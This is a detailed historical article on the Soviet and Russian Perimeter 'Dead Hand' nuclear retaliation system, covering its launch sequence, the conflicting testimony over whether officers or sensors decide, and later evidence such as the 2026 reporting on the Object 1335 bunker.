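# The Soviet Perimeter "Dead Hand" System: History, Design and Debate

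## What Perimeter was built to do and how a launch order would travel

Perimeter is a backup system for sending launch orders to Soviet, and later Russian, nuclear forces. The Soviet Union developed it in the 1970s and early 1980s and brought it into service in the mid-1980s. It is designed to get a retaliatory order through even if a nuclear attack has killed the country's leaders and wrecked normal communications. Command missiles, which carry a radio transmitter in place of a warhead, broadcast the launch order in flight to the nuclear missiles below.

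Many writers use "Perimeter" for all the sensors, bunkers and procedures around those missiles. Journalists more often call the system the Dead Hand, but they don't all mean the same thing by it. Pavel Podvig, who runs the Russian Nuclear Forces Project, uses "Dead Hand" for the general approach of letting an order go out after the leadership is gone. *Is the Dead Hand back?* (Podvig, 2026) describes Perimeter itself as only one of many communication channels serving that approach. Other writers reserve "Dead Hand" for a version in which machines alone would give the order, and the main dispute about the system is whether such a version ever operated. The system's secrecy is also puzzling, because a guarantee of retaliation can deter only an attacker who knows about it. Most outsiders first heard of the system after the Soviet Union had collapsed, from *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair,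 1993), a newspaper article by an American nuclear analyst who had interviewed its designers and operators.

### Retaliation after ride-out

Strategic missiles take 15 to 30 minutes to reach their targets, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2015). A government under attack can respond during that time or after it. Launch on warning means firing on the evidence of satellites and radars alone, before any warhead has exploded. Launch from under attack means waiting for the first explosions and then firing while other enemy warheads are still on their way. Retaliation after ride-out means absorbing the attack and striking back with the weapons that survive.

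Soviet planners settled on ride-out around 1970. Before that, they had given little attention to how the forces would be used, according to *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025). They seem to have assumed that a crisis would leave time to send orders, and that enough launchers would either survive or fire first. A dispute between rival missile design bureaus, known as the "small civil war", led the government to set up a commission, which recommended hardened silos and a "deep second strike", another name for ride-out. Planners also considered launch on warning but rejected it.

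Geography severely limited the Soviet Union's warning of an attack. Unlike the United States, it had no radars stationed beyond its own territory, so its radars detected incoming warheads late. The satellites it began developing in the early 1970s could independently confirm an attack, but they did not add decision time because a cautious commander would still want the radars to agree.

Soviet leaders also had less need to launch their missiles before an attack could destroy them. American missiles of the 1970s were not accurate enough to destroy most Soviet silos, and the planned retaliation was small compared with the arsenals. Podvig cites a Soviet document in which only about 15 percent of mobile launchers were assumed to survive, and these were still expected to be able to destroy 80 targets in the United States.

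Not every account agrees that ride-out came first. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 reference book that Podvig edited, called launch on warning the main Soviet option. Gennady Khromov, who had worked with the Soviet Military Industrial Commission since the 1960s, corrected this in notes he wrote in a copy of the Russian edition. Podvig's website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2019), later published two of the notes. Khromov wrote that the chapter's claim rested on a misread Russian term. The strike it described as launch on warning was launch from under attack, which could be ordered only after the first nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Ride-out remained the primary option, partly because it gave more time to decide.

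Khromov was well placed to know, and Podvig also cites a book by Valery Yarynich, a colonel who worked on the command system, as evidence that the practice was to wait for explosions. But waiting looks more like a rule of procedure than a physical barrier, since Podvig accepts that the system technically allowed a true launch on warning while the leaders were alive to order one.

### The danger of a decapitating strike

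A plan to ride out an attack and then retaliate deters only if the order to retaliate can still get through. A decapitating strike aims to kill the leaders and cut their communications before they can give that order. Against a country that waits to be hit, such a strike might work with a small number of warheads. The Soviet Union was especially exposed because it concentrated nuclear decisions among its top leaders. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* notes that this centralization could have prevented any retaliation once the leadership and the central command post were destroyed.

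The United States dealt with the same problem largely by delegating authority in advance. According to Blair, certain military commanders could order retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. Soviet designers relied more on machinery. Their system kept authority at the top for as long as possible and passed it down only under set conditions.

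Work on Perimeter began in the 1970s, so the Soviet fear of an attack on the country's leadership predates the American weapons usually blamed for it. Two decisions around 1980 increased that fear. In December 1979 NATO decided to station Pershing II missiles in West Germany, where they began to arrive in late 1983. Soviet officials feared that these accurate missiles could hit Moscow within about ten minutes of launch, but American officials said they lacked the range. In July 1980 President Carter signed Presidential Directive 59, which gave more weight to Soviet leaders and command posts as targets.

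Soviet silos also looked less safe. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), an earlier article by Podvig, recounts how Washington, worried about the survival of its own missiles, had sought land-based missiles that could survive an attack and then destroy Soviet silos. The CIA (1986) judged that Soviet planners recognized the threat from new American systems and had put much effort over the previous decade into making their leadership and command system more survivable.

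One Soviet response, in the early 1980s, was to add the option of launching from under attack. This required missiles hardened to take off while neighbouring silos were being hit. The R-36M2, a heavy silo missile, got a black coating that apparently helped it fly through a mushroom cloud. According to Khromov, the program cost about as much as building hardened silos had a decade earlier. Launching from under attack also made heavier demands on the command system. The order has to arrive within minutes of the first explosions, when the command posts may already be gone, whereas after a ride-out it is still useful an hour late.

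### From the first alarm to the last launch

The sequence below combines several accounts, mainly Podvig's and Blair's. No Soviet operating manual is public, so all of these accounts rest on interviews, memoirs and a few documents.

1. Alarm (machines, with officers checking). Satellites or radars register missiles, and the warning system grades the threat, from "a single target" up to "a massive launch". Officers at the warning centres assess the signal before the General Staff, the central military command, acts on it, though the largest alarms may travel up the chain automatically. In January 1978 a commander showing a radar's computer to a visiting party official ran it in training mode, and a fictitious Chinese attack reached the General Staff's command post. The early-warning army called it off about seven minutes before the projected impact.

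2. Conference (people). The duty officer at the General Staff connects the leaders over a secure network called Kavkaz. The call probably had to include the General Secretary, the minister of defence and the chief of the General Staff. Podvig considers it almost certain that the General Secretary could not order a launch alone.

3. Preliminary command (people). If they agree, the leaders use portable terminals, the "nuclear suitcases" called Cheget, to send the preliminary command. In peacetime the equipment is physically incapable of executing a launch order, and this command makes it capable. It also authorizes at least one reserve command post, a protected backup centre, to issue the order later if certain conditions hold. No missile leaves its silo at this stage. In the present Russian arrangement, according to Ryabikhin (2019), in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*, the permission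 takes effect only when the code has come from at least two of the three terminals.

4. Confirmation (machines). Seismic instruments and other detectors look for nuclear explosions on the country's territory. If the leaders are still alive and in contact, they can now order a launch or hold back. Khromov told Podvig that they might not have answered a single detonation, presumably because they would have taken it for an accident.

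5. Loss of contact (machines). Equipment at the reserve command post registers that its links to the leadership and the General Staff have gone dead.

6. Launch order (people, by most accounts). The reserve post can now issue the order with its own authorization codes. How much choice its officers have is the disputed point. Blair described a small team carrying out "certain mechanical procedures" inside an otherwise automatic apparatus, while Khodorkovsky (2026), in *Could a machine give Russia's nuclear launch order?*, describes officers with the authority to make the final decision.

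7. Flight of the command missiles (machines). A buried low-frequency antenna sends the order to command missiles as far as 600 miles away. They record the instructions, fire themselves and fly over the missile fields, broadcasting the order and the release codes. Blair gave the flight as 30 minutes, the 2001 chapter as anything from 20 to 50.

8. Launch of the surviving missiles (machines). Missiles in silos pick up the signal and take off without any action by their crews. Blair wrote that truck-mounted missiles would do the same. Podvig is more careful here: later versions of Perimeter also reach mobile regiments, submarines and bombers, but he describes crewless launch only for silos.

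In an ordinary launch, the crews in the field are a safeguard because they can doubt an order or refuse it. Perimeter bypasses them, so once the reserve post has sent its order, nobody further down can stop a silo missile. Control over the launch therefore depends heavily on the preliminary command and on what happens inside the reserve post.

Blair's article describes a "fail deadly" message that is almost certainly the preliminary command under another name, since both remove a block and conditionally hand over authority. The General Staff sends this message, which contains part of the codes that unlock the missiles, to a special radio station. The station can then act on its own if it loses contact and detects explosions. Blair says that the military held all the necessary codes, whereas Podvig says that the preliminary command requires the national leadership's approval. The 2001 chapter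 divides the step into a preliminary command to the forces and a separate authorization to the reserve post, and supposes that both would probably be sent together.

### When authority passes to the bunker

The reserve post gains the authority to order a launch only when three conditions are all met: the leaders have enabled the system by sending the preliminary command, the sensors have detected nuclear explosions on national territory, and the post has lost contact with both the leadership and the General Staff.

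| Enabled? | Explosions? | Contact lost? | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Ordinary peacetime. The equipment cannot pass on a launch order. |
| No | No | Yes | A communications fault. The bunker has no authority. |
| No | Yes | No | The leaders are alive and can confer and send the preliminary command. |
| No | Yes | Yes | A strike has killed the leaders before they enabled the system. The bunker has no authority. |
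| Yes | No | No | The alarm was false, or the warheads are still in flight. Everyone waits. |
| Yes | No | Yes | The links have failed without a nuclear attack. The bunker waits. |
| Yes | Yes | No | The leaders decide whether to retaliate. |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Authority passes to the reserve command post. |

If the satellites mistook sunlight for a salvo of missiles and alarmed leaders sent the preliminary command, Perimeter would not launch, because its sensors would have detected no nuclear explosions and its bunker would still be in contact with Moscow. If a power failure then cut the bunker's lines to Moscow, the lack of nuclear explosions would still prevent a launch. Podvig therefore thinks that people exaggerate the danger of the false alarm of September 1983, when the satellite system reported several American missiles and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report to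 be wrong. In Podvig's view, the most that the Soviet leadership could have done on that warning was send the preliminary command.

In the fourth row, a surprise attack reaches Moscow before the leaders have finished their conference. Those in the bunker would then have explosions all around them and no authority to respond, at least under the published rules. Faster missiles made this outcome more likely, which helps to explain why Pershing II caused such alarm. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, the supreme commander could avoid this problem by sending the preliminary command during a crisis, before any warning of attack. But the first answer would then be yes for as long as the crisis lasted, leaving two safeguards instead of three.

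One warhead launched at Moscow by accident could meet both conditions at once, by setting off the explosion sensors and cutting the communication links. It is not publicly known whether the equipment required several explosions, or explosions in particular places. If it required neither, the judgment of the people in the bunker would be the only safeguard against a retaliatory launch after such an accident.

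### The test of 13 November 1984

The best-known test of Perimeter took place on 13 November 1984. According to Blair, who later reconstructed the exercise from interviews, American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles launched 40 minutes apart that day and saw nothing unusual in them at the time. The General Staff sent the "fail deadly" message from a simulated war room in Leningrad to the radio station in the Moscow military district, which passed a launch order to a command missile at Kapustin Yar, a test range near the lower Volga. The command missile, built on the SS-20 (the Western name for the Soviet Pioneer), flew within radio range of a base in Kazakhstan and relayed the order from space. An SS-18, a heavy intercontinental missile, then left its silo at the base and flew to a test area on the Kamchatka peninsula in the Far East. Smith, in *Russia's Doomsday Machine was real*,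 gives the same date and interval and calls the launches the system's first operational test.

A declassified American report supports part of this. *Soviet Mobile Missile Activity 1 October-31 December 1984 Summary Report 26* (1985), by NPIC, the US government's centre for analysing satellite photographs, records three launches from Kapustin Yar in that quarter of a missile it calls the KY-14. NPIC assessed the KY-14 as a standard SS-20 booster carrying a communications payload instead of a weapon. Censors blacked out the dates, so matching one of these launches to 13 November is an inference. But the report shows that by February 1985 American analysts knew the Soviet Union was flying radio transmitters on SS-20s, even if they had not worked out what the transmitters were for.

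If Blair's reconstruction is right, the test showed that a radio station could send an order through a command missile to a distant silo and launch the missile there. It could not show whether an officer or an automatic system would give the order in a war, because the launch would look the same from space either way. Since nobody had attacked the Soviet Union or killed its leaders, the exercise must also have simulated the explosions and the silence from Moscow or left them out.

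### Entry into service and later command missiles

Perimeter entered service in the mid-1980s, though sources disagree by about a year on the date. Khodorkovsky, the exiled Russian businessman and opposition figure, dates the start of combat duty to January 1985, two months after the Kapustin Yar test. The Independent's *The Dead Hand by David E Hoffman*, a review of the American journalist's history of the arms race, also gives 1985. Ryabikhin, citing the Russian defence ministry's website, gives 1986. The dates may refer to different milestones, such as first going on duty and formal acceptance, though none of the three sources makes that distinction.

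The first command missile, the 15A11, stood in a silo. It was a variant of the MR-UR-100, an intercontinental missile that normally carried up to four warheads, and was test-flown at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan, according to RussianSpaceWeb's *MR-UR-100 missile*. An enemy can find and target a fixed silo, and the later command missiles that Khodorkovsky lists were mobile. The first of these, Gorn, used the Pioneer, the same missile that Blair placed in the 1984 test. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles required the Soviet Union to scrap its Pioneers. Sirena used the Topol, a truck-mounted intercontinental missile that the treaty did not cover. Blair's 1993 article already mentions command missiles on Topol launchers (SS-25 in Western usage). The newest, Sirena-M, uses the Yars, the Topol's successor, and Russia planned to have it delivered by 2025.

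## What officers and designers said about who would decide

Most of the evidence on whether a person or a machine would give the launch order comes from officers and designers who began to talk after the Soviet Union collapsed. They contradict each other, and one of them says another got the automatic version stopped.

### The interviews of 1992 and 1993

John Hines, a former US Army officer and Soviet specialist, interviewed retired Soviet generals, missile designers and party officials for a Pentagon contractor. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) collects the interviews, and the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, published them in 2009. The records in it are, in order of preference, transcripts of tapes, records based on notes, and summaries the interviewer wrote from memory. Four of the interviews, only one of them from a tape,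 use "Dead Hand" to mean an automatic trigger for the command missiles.

Colonel-General Varfolomei Korobushin spoke first, on 10 December 1992. For ten years he had been first deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operate the land-based missiles. He had been responsible for their control systems, so he could be expected to know what equipment the service had. Hines asked him whether Presidential Directive 59, Carter's order on targeting Soviet leaders and command posts, had influenced the General Staff. Korobushin said it had, but that the directive would have been futile. He said a system now in place would launch every remaining missile even if an attack had destroyed all the leaders and nuclear command centres.

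According to Korobushin, a combination of light, radioactivity and excess air pressure would trigger the system. It would then launch command missiles from silos more than twice as hard as ordinary ones, without anyone pushing a button. Hines asked whether an earthquake could set it off by accident. "The system is not on," Korobushin replied, adding that it would be activated only during a crisis.

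Four days later Hines raised the subject with Colonel-General Andrian Danilevich, who had served on the General Staff from 1964 to 1990 and had directed the writing of its top-secret manual on strategy. This is the taped interview, and it is the hardest to follow. In the transcript by Hines and colleagues, Danilevich said that the Soviet military had first worked on preventing unauthorized launches and then on guaranteeing that a launch could happen. One solution was a missile that would go up after an attack and signal the remaining weapons to fire, but only once seismic activity had shown that the hit was massive. He compared it to the American Emergency Rocket Communications System, which also put transmitters on missiles. Hines pointed out that in the American system someone had to push a button. Danilevich said this was right, but it is unclear whether he meant the American system, the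 Soviet one or both.

Hines then asked directly about automatic systems that would guarantee retaliation after the leaders were dead. Danilevich said both countries had had such ideas, but "automation is automation" and the system could start a nuclear war by accident. He said the Soviet side had rejected the idea and had not developed it in practice.

Hines asked Danilevich about a system that could be turned on and off. Danilevich did not say whether anyone had considered that. He talked instead about relying on mobile missiles and submarines, which an enemy could hardly destroy, and on a series of command centres that could send the order. He ended his list of ways to send it with "the system of automatic missiles". He evidently took the command missiles for granted while denying that a machine would make the decision. But his denial does not clearly cover the trigger Korobushin had described,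 which stays off until a crisis.

Vitaly Kataev gave the most mechanical description, on 23 June 1993. He had been a senior adviser in the Central Committee department that oversaw the defence industry, and he had attended high-level meetings on which missiles to develop and buy. Hines (1995), in *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985*, a doctoral thesis that also reproduces the interviews, records him as saying that each command missile stood near a cluster of silos and was linked to those silos in particular. It could be launched in two ways:

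- **By order from the centre.** The leaders have decided to launch, but too little time remains before impact for the normal procedures.
- **By the Dead Hand.** A decision maker at the centre unblocks a mechanism that otherwise prevents firing. Control then passes to automatic triggers attached to each command missile, which fire it when their sensors register the light, seismic shock, radiation or change in atmospheric density from a nuclear strike.

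Kataev stressed that the leaders would unblock the Dead Hand only in an extremely threatening situation, and that they would expect to be dead by the time the command missiles fired. A human would therefore still make a decision, but before any attack and without knowing whether one would come.

The designers had a practical reason to consider something so drastic. Aleksei Kalashnikov, a former head of the Rocket Forces' committee on science and technology, told the same project that only 2 percent of Soviet missiles could be launched after an all-out attack. TsNIIMash, the missile industry's main research institute, estimated 6 percent, and the Rocket Forces' own institute estimated 10 percent. Kalashnikov thought that even among silos that survived, only two in a hundred would be able to fire. He blamed the command and communications system, which he called the country's Achilles' heel.

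Viktor Surikov, deputy director of TsNIIMash from 1976 to 1992, told Hines on 11 September 1993 that he and his subordinates had designed the Dead Hand, including its seismic, light and radiation sensors. It was to launch the command missiles if the leaders were dead or unable to communicate. According to the record of the conversation by Hines and colleagues, Surikov briefed his director, Yuri Mozzhorin, and Oleg Baklanov, the party's secretary for military industry, and both approved the design. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, chief of the General Staff, then rejected it on the advice of Korobushin, a general he trusted. Korobushin had told Hines nine months before Surikov's interview that the system was in place. Surikov said the trigger "was never realized".

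### Blair's disclosure and Yarynich's reply

Blair's article appeared in the New York Times on 8 October 1993, less than a month after Surikov's interview. Blair wrote that the Soviet system allowed thousands of warheads to be launched automatically if the top commanders had been killed. His account is compatible with the small team and its "mechanical procedures" if the team had nothing to decide, but he did not say whether the team could refuse to launch. He did not name his Russian sources. He reported that American officials had corroborated key details but did not say which.

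*Nuclear threat from beyond the grave* (Cornwell, 1993) reported the disclosure in The Independent that same day but did not mention the small team. Cornwell wrote that, if Blair was right, no one in Russia could reverse a sensor's mistake. The Pentagon had no comment. Other specialists whom the New York Times consulted thought Blair's theory unlikely but by no means impossible. The disclosure came within days of the armed confrontation in Moscow between President Yeltsin and his parliament, when American experts were already uneasy about who controlled the Russian arsenal.

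Colonel Valery Yarynich, by then retired from the Strategic Rocket Forces, answered Blair in the same newspaper. His article, "The Doomsday Machine's Safety Catch", ran on 1 February 1994, although at least one bibliography lists it under 1993, which would place it eight months before Blair's article. As the title suggests, Yarynich argued that the system had safeguards and did not deny that it existed.

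He explained these more fully in his 2003 book *C3: Nuclear Command, Control, Cooperation*, which Podvig cites for the Soviet practice of waiting for explosions. The book gives the same procedure described earlier, in which the people in the reserve command post can send the launch order only when all three conditions are met.

Two accounts in 2009 brought this version to a much larger public. David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* described duty officers in a bunker deep underground who had to go through a checklist of the three conditions before they could launch. Hoffman also wrote that the Soviets had considered a fully automatic system, with no officers, but abandoned it.

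Nicholas Thompson, writing in Wired, described the same conditions as a chain of tests and added the case in which the sensors detected an explosion but the lines to the General Staff still worked. The system would then shut down, he wrote, if no further signs of attack appeared for somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour, on the assumption that someone in authority was still alive. If the lines were dead, launch authority would pass to whoever was on duty in the bunker, who might be a senior official sent there for the crisis or a junior officer in his twenties.

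The shutdown would be a useful safeguard after a single accidental explosion in the provinces, but not after one that cut the lines to Moscow.

Thompson's main source was Yarynich, then 72. In the opening of the article, reprinted in History News Network's *Russians had an actual Doomsday Machine*, Yarynich praises Perimeter and tells Thompson, "We remove unique responsibility from high politicians and the military." He presumably meant that no leader would have to decide alone, within a few minutes, whether to launch. But by his own account, the final responsibility then fell on the officers in the bunker, and he could not say whether he would have launched.

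### How much the witnesses support one another

Blair, Hoffman and Thompson all describe people in the bunker, but all three accounts draw on Yarynich, so they are closer to one confirmation than three. Blair also headed the Center for Defense Information, the Washington institute that published Yarynich's book, when it came out. Yarynich may still be right. He had worked on the command system, he spoke under his own name, and he was still giving much the same account 15 years after his reply to Blair. But he admired Perimeter and wanted others to see it as a source of safety, so he had a reason to emphasize the human safeguard.

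Hines's interviews are a useful check because nothing in them suggests that Yarynich was involved. None of the four men mentioned a duty crew with a checklist, but two of them, Danilevich and Surikov, said the Soviets had considered an automatic trigger and rejected it, as Hoffman later wrote. The evidence for that rejection is therefore stronger than the evidence for the officers who were supposed to make an automatic trigger unnecessary.

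Korobushin and Kataev, by contrast, said the automatic trigger existed. Their accounts are not fully independent of each other either, because Korobushin was interviewed in Kataev's office and Kataev joined in. Hines and his colleagues tried to question people separately so that they wouldn't influence each other's answers, but sometimes had to include those who had arranged a meeting.

The dispute between Korobushin and Surikov is harder to settle, since each was in a position to know. Surikov is unlikely to have invented the rejection of his own work if he wanted to impress an American visitor. But he could speak with authority only about his own design, and according to several of the interviews, the Soviet missile industry routinely built two or more competing systems for the same job. The military could therefore have rejected the TsNIIMash trigger and accepted another.

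Korobushin had a motive to exaggerate. He was answering a question about an American plan to target Soviet leaders, and Hines remembered him revealing the system "somewhat spontaneously and with anger". Telling an American that killing the leadership would achieve nothing is itself a form of deterrence. If Surikov was right, Korobushin had himself advised against the trigger and then told Hines that it was in place, so he was not merely misinformed. Alternatively, he may have been describing the command missiles and their sensors, which by most accounts did exist, without mentioning the people involved.

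Surikov's account also has a problem with dates. Hines inferred that Akhromeev rejected the trigger after becoming chief of the General Staff in September 1984, which would be around the time of the November test and shortly before Perimeter entered service. That timing would fit a decision to accept the command missiles but refuse the automatic trigger. But Baklanov, whom Surikov called the party's secretary for military industry, took that post only in 1988, after serving as the minister in charge of the missile industry. Either Surikov used a later title for an earlier briefing, as people often do, or he was describing a proposal to automate a system that had already been on duty for three years.

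In June 1993 Hines asked Yuri Kirshin, a retired major general who had headed the strategy department in the General Staff's directorate for military science, whether Korobushin or Danilevich would be better informed. Kirshin chose Danilevich, because the Rocket Forces were not told the most sensitive details of scenarios and doctrine. This helps to explain another disagreement between the two generals. Korobushin insisted that the Soviet Union had never considered limited nuclear strikes even in theory, while Danilevich said that a small circle in the General Staff had planned some. But Hines had asked about doctrine, not hardware, and Kirshin called Korobushin technically very knowledgeable. Korobushin may well have known better than Danilevich whether a particular device had been installed in the Rocket Forces' silos.

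Hines concluded that the Soviet Union had very probably deployed the command missiles and had designed, and possibly prototyped, the automatic trigger. He thought it unclear whether the trigger was ever fully deployed and activated. His dates are less convincing. He put the command missiles in service by the mid-to-late 1970s, but the other evidence points to flight tests in 1984 and service soon afterwards. Kataev's interview does not support such an early date. When asked whether the missiles were operational by 1981, he said only that they definitely were by the early 1980s. The question was about the missiles, so his answer does not date the trigger.

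*Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009), which accompanied the National Security Archive's publication of the interviews, likewise treated the trigger as an open question. Burr and Savranskaya wrote that "several" interviewees had said it was deployed, but of the four they cited, two had said it was and two had said it was not. They also noted that Blair and Steven Zaloga, a historian of Soviet missiles, both believed the system had gone into operation with an automatic trigger. Blair was still arguing this in 2003, the year his institute published Yarynich's book.

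### The relay, the sensors and the decision

Some of these contradictions arise because the witnesses used "automatic" for three different things: the relay, in which silo missiles launch on a signal from the command missiles; the sensors that detect explosions; and the decision to launch. In the semi-automatic mode, the relay and sensors are automatic, but a person decides whether to launch.

| Witness | Relay | Sensors | Decision to launch |
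|---|---|---|---|
| Korobushin, 1992 | In place | In place, off until a crisis | Automatic once the system is on |
| Danilevich, 1992 | Built | Seismic signs of a massive hit needed first | Automatic version rejected |
| Kataev, 1993 | Operational by the early 1980s | Attached to each command missile | Either an order from the centre or the sensors, once unblocked |
| Surikov, 1993 | Did not say whether it was built | Designed by his team, never put into use | Automatic in the design, which Akhromeev rejected |
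| Blair, 1993 | Tested in 1984, in service | Detect explosions and loss of contact | Small team carries out "mechanical procedures" |
| Yarynich, 1994–2009 | In service | Help to establish that the conditions are met | Officers in the bunker |

On this reading, Danilevich's statements are consistent. He said that missiles transmitted the order automatically after a seismic alarm and also that nobody had built an automatic system, but the first statement concerns relaying the order and the second concerns the decision to give it. Much of Blair's article is also compatible with Yarynich's reply, since Yarynich did not dispute Blair's description of a machine that would carry an order across the country and launch missiles without their crews. Even Kataev's two triggers fit this reading if only the first, an order from the centre, was in use.

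His second trigger contradicts what Danilevich, Surikov and Yarynich said. Kataev and Korobushin described a mode in which the sensors would launch the command missiles automatically once someone had switched the system on. The other three said that the Soviet Union had not adopted such a mode. The accounts conflict even if the system was kept off in peacetime, because Yarynich's version also required the leaders' authorization in advance. They differ on whether sensors or an officer would control the launch after that authorization.

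The witnesses also disagree about where the launch would be triggered. Kataev placed a separate trigger at each command missile. Blair and Yarynich described a central post that would gather the evidence and send one order to all the command missiles. These could be two designs or two stages of one design. Kataev may have known the earlier version best, since his post as adviser ended in 1985.

Blair and Yarynich disagree less about the facts than about how to describe them. The men Blair describes as carrying out "mechanical procedures" may be the same men Yarynich describes as making a decision. An officer whose checklist is complete could have strict orders to launch and still be physically able to do nothing. Yarynich doubted what he himself would have done, which implies that the officer could hold back, but not that his orders allowed it.

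## What documents and official statements show, from 1985 to 2026

### The Belyakov memorandum

The best documentary evidence on who would decide to retaliate dates from 1985, around the time Perimeter entered service, so it does not depend on anyone's memory. Oleg Belyakov headed the Central Committee department that oversaw the defence industry. One of his complaints in an internal paper on making the Soviet strategic forces more effective was that a proposal for a fully automated retaliation system had been neglected. The top leadership would switch this system on in a crisis and notify the adversary. Belyakov called the proposal "extremely important from the military and political point of view". Podvig published a copy of the paper, with a translated extract, in 2006 on his website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces.

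If Perimeter had gone on duty with such a mode, Belyakov would have had no reason to complain. He was well placed to know, because his department oversaw the industry that would have built the sensors, computers and communication links an automatic trigger needs. He was also writing for other Soviet officials, so he had no American listener to impress, unlike the generals who later talked to Hines.

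The memorandum weakens the testimony of Kataev, who worked in Belyakov's department. The Dead Hand Kataev described in 1993 closely resembles the proposal, so he may have remembered a plan as a deployed system. Surikov's account fits the memorandum better, because he said Marshal Akhromeev had rejected the automatic trigger. Akhromeev was chief of the General Staff from 1984 to 1988, so he could have rejected it before or after Belyakov's complaint.

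But the Soviet Union could have adopted an automatic mode after 1985, and Korobushin was describing a system in place in 1992. Belyakov's department also supervised industry rather than war plans, so the General Staff may have had procedures he didn't know about. It is also unclear from his complaint whether the existing equipment could have run automatically.

According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, the original plan for Perimeter used a timer. The supreme commander could activate the system's command post at the first signs of an attack, and the command missiles would launch automatically if no order to stop arrived within a set period. A leader who feared a false alarm could start the timer and cancel later, but if the leader died, the timer would run out. The chapter's description of this plan includes no requirement for a nuclear explosion, so a broken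 communication line might also have led to a launch.

Soviet planners rejected the timer because they feared they might be unable to stop it once it started. The chapter concludes that "by all indications" Perimeter never entered service in that form, and that the command missiles need a human order from the central or a reserve command post. This supports the memorandum less than it appears to. According to the chapter's notes, there is almost no public information on the Russian command system, and the sources include works by Blair, Yarynich and Zaloga. Blair and Zaloga both believed there was an automatic trigger, so the chapter's conclusion on this point is effectively Yarynich's.

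### Statements by Russian officials and officers

Serving officials have confirmed very little about Perimeter. On 23 November 2018 the state news agency TASS asked Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov about experts who had called the Dead Hand ineffective. *Diplomat describes Russia's nuclear arms control system as effective and secure* (TASS, 2018) reports that he called Russia's nuclear control system "highly secure and effective" and said those responsible for it made changes as the situation required. He refused to discuss names, codes or algorithms. The article also states that the system can retaliate automatically, but this comes from TASS's background text, not from Ryabkov. He would probably have given the same answer whether or not Perimeter was working, since a deputy foreign minister would be unlikely to tell a reporter that his country's retaliation might fail.

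Secondhand accounts say that Sergei Karakaev, the commander of the Strategic Rocket Forces, confirmed more plainly in a December 2011 interview that Perimeter exists. His statement would be stronger evidence than a diplomat's because the system serves his forces, though he too had an interest in making retaliation look certain.

The best-known official remark about Dead Hand was a taunt by Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president who was then deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council. In July 2025 President Trump called the Russian and Indian economies "dead" and warned Medvedev that he was entering dangerous territory. Medvedev replied on Telegram on 31 July, suggesting that Trump recall his favourite films about the walking dead and think how dangerous a "dead hand" could be, "even one that doesn't exist in nature". TASS's *Medvedev reminds Trump about dangers of 'walking dead'* (2025)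 gives this wording and also records a laughing emoji. The German broadcaster DW translated the phrase as "the fabled 'Dead Hand'". Taken literally, the TASS wording means that the system doesn't exist, so Medvedev could make a threat and still pass it off as a joke.

Trump took it as a threat. Meduza's *Trump orders two nuclear submarines to appropriate regions* (2025) reported that on 1 August he moved the submarines "just in case these foolish and inflammatory statements are more than just that". He did not say whether they were nuclear-powered or nuclear-armed, and the US Navy declined to comment, according to RFE/RL. The two men were quarrelling over Trump's deadline for Russia to end its war in Ukraine. Neither said anything about how the system worked.

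Retired officers have said more. Colonel-General Viktor Yesin, who led the main staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces from 1994 to 1996, discussed Perimeter with the weekly *Zvezda*, the news agency Interfax-AVN reported on 9 November 2018. *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?*, a post on a blog about Russian defence policy, translates him as saying that the system was "functioning, and it is even improved". He added that by the time it came into use, Russia would have few missiles left to launch.

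Yesin was arguing that Russia should adopt a doctrine of pre-emptive attack if the United States stationed missiles in Europe. A system that guaranteed strong retaliation would have weakened his case, so he had little reason to exaggerate Perimeter's condition. He is therefore the most useful witness on whether the system was still in service, although he had left his post 22 years earlier. He did not say who or what would give the launch order.

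The same blog summarizes a contrary account that Mikhail Timoshenko, a retired colonel, had given in the newspaper *Komsomolskaya Pravda*. He claimed that the system evaluated the situation and made decisions independently, but that Russia took it off combat duty in June 1995 as part of the START I arms treaty, at the insistence of its American "friends". The blog's author put a question mark after the treaty's name. Timoshenko may have been thinking of the silo-based command missile, but retiring it would not have ended the system, because Blair had already listed mobile command missiles in 1993. Timoshenko's sarcasm about "friends" also suggests that he cared more about airing a grievance than getting the history right.

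### The expansion of Object 1335

In September 2026, much more detailed evidence appeared about one of the reserve command posts, Object 1335, deep under the mountain Kosvinsky Kamen in the northern Urals. Danwatch, a Danish outlet, had investigated it jointly with the Sunday Times and the Dossier Center, a Russian investigative group founded by Khodorkovsky. According to Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026), its reporters spent many months in 2024 collecting more than two million Russian military procurement documents from a public database. They used computer scripts and a network of servers in Russia, Kazakhstan and Belarus because the Russian authorities repeatedly tried to restrict access.

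The documents record thousands of orders for Object 1335, beginning in 2018. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia upgrades secret Ural bunker tied to 'Dead Hand' nuclear command system* (2026) lists totals up to August 2024, including at least 22,000 tonnes of steel, 56,500 tonnes of cement and around 600 kilometres of electrical cable. Professor Per Goltermann of the Technical University of Denmark estimated that the cement would make about 150,000 cubic metres of concrete. Construction records list at least 24 underground spaces, and the main entrance is about 2.5 kilometres in a straight line from the emergency exits. One former soldier said people could travel through the tunnels by bus. Satellite images show what appear to be six new entrances.

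In 2019 Russia bought refrigeration equipment for the site with a combined capacity of about 5 megawatts, which the Dossier Center linked to the heat from transmitters, computers and communications equipment that run continuously. The orders also include filters against radioactive dust and chemical and biological agents, which make sense only if people are supposed to stay inside during an attack. One procurement document calls for permanent facilities for personnel on combat duty. These documents are written evidence of a crew in this bunker, while the evidence of a crew in the Soviet period is largely Yarynich's account. They do not show whether the launch order depended on the crew, who would need air and living quarters either way.

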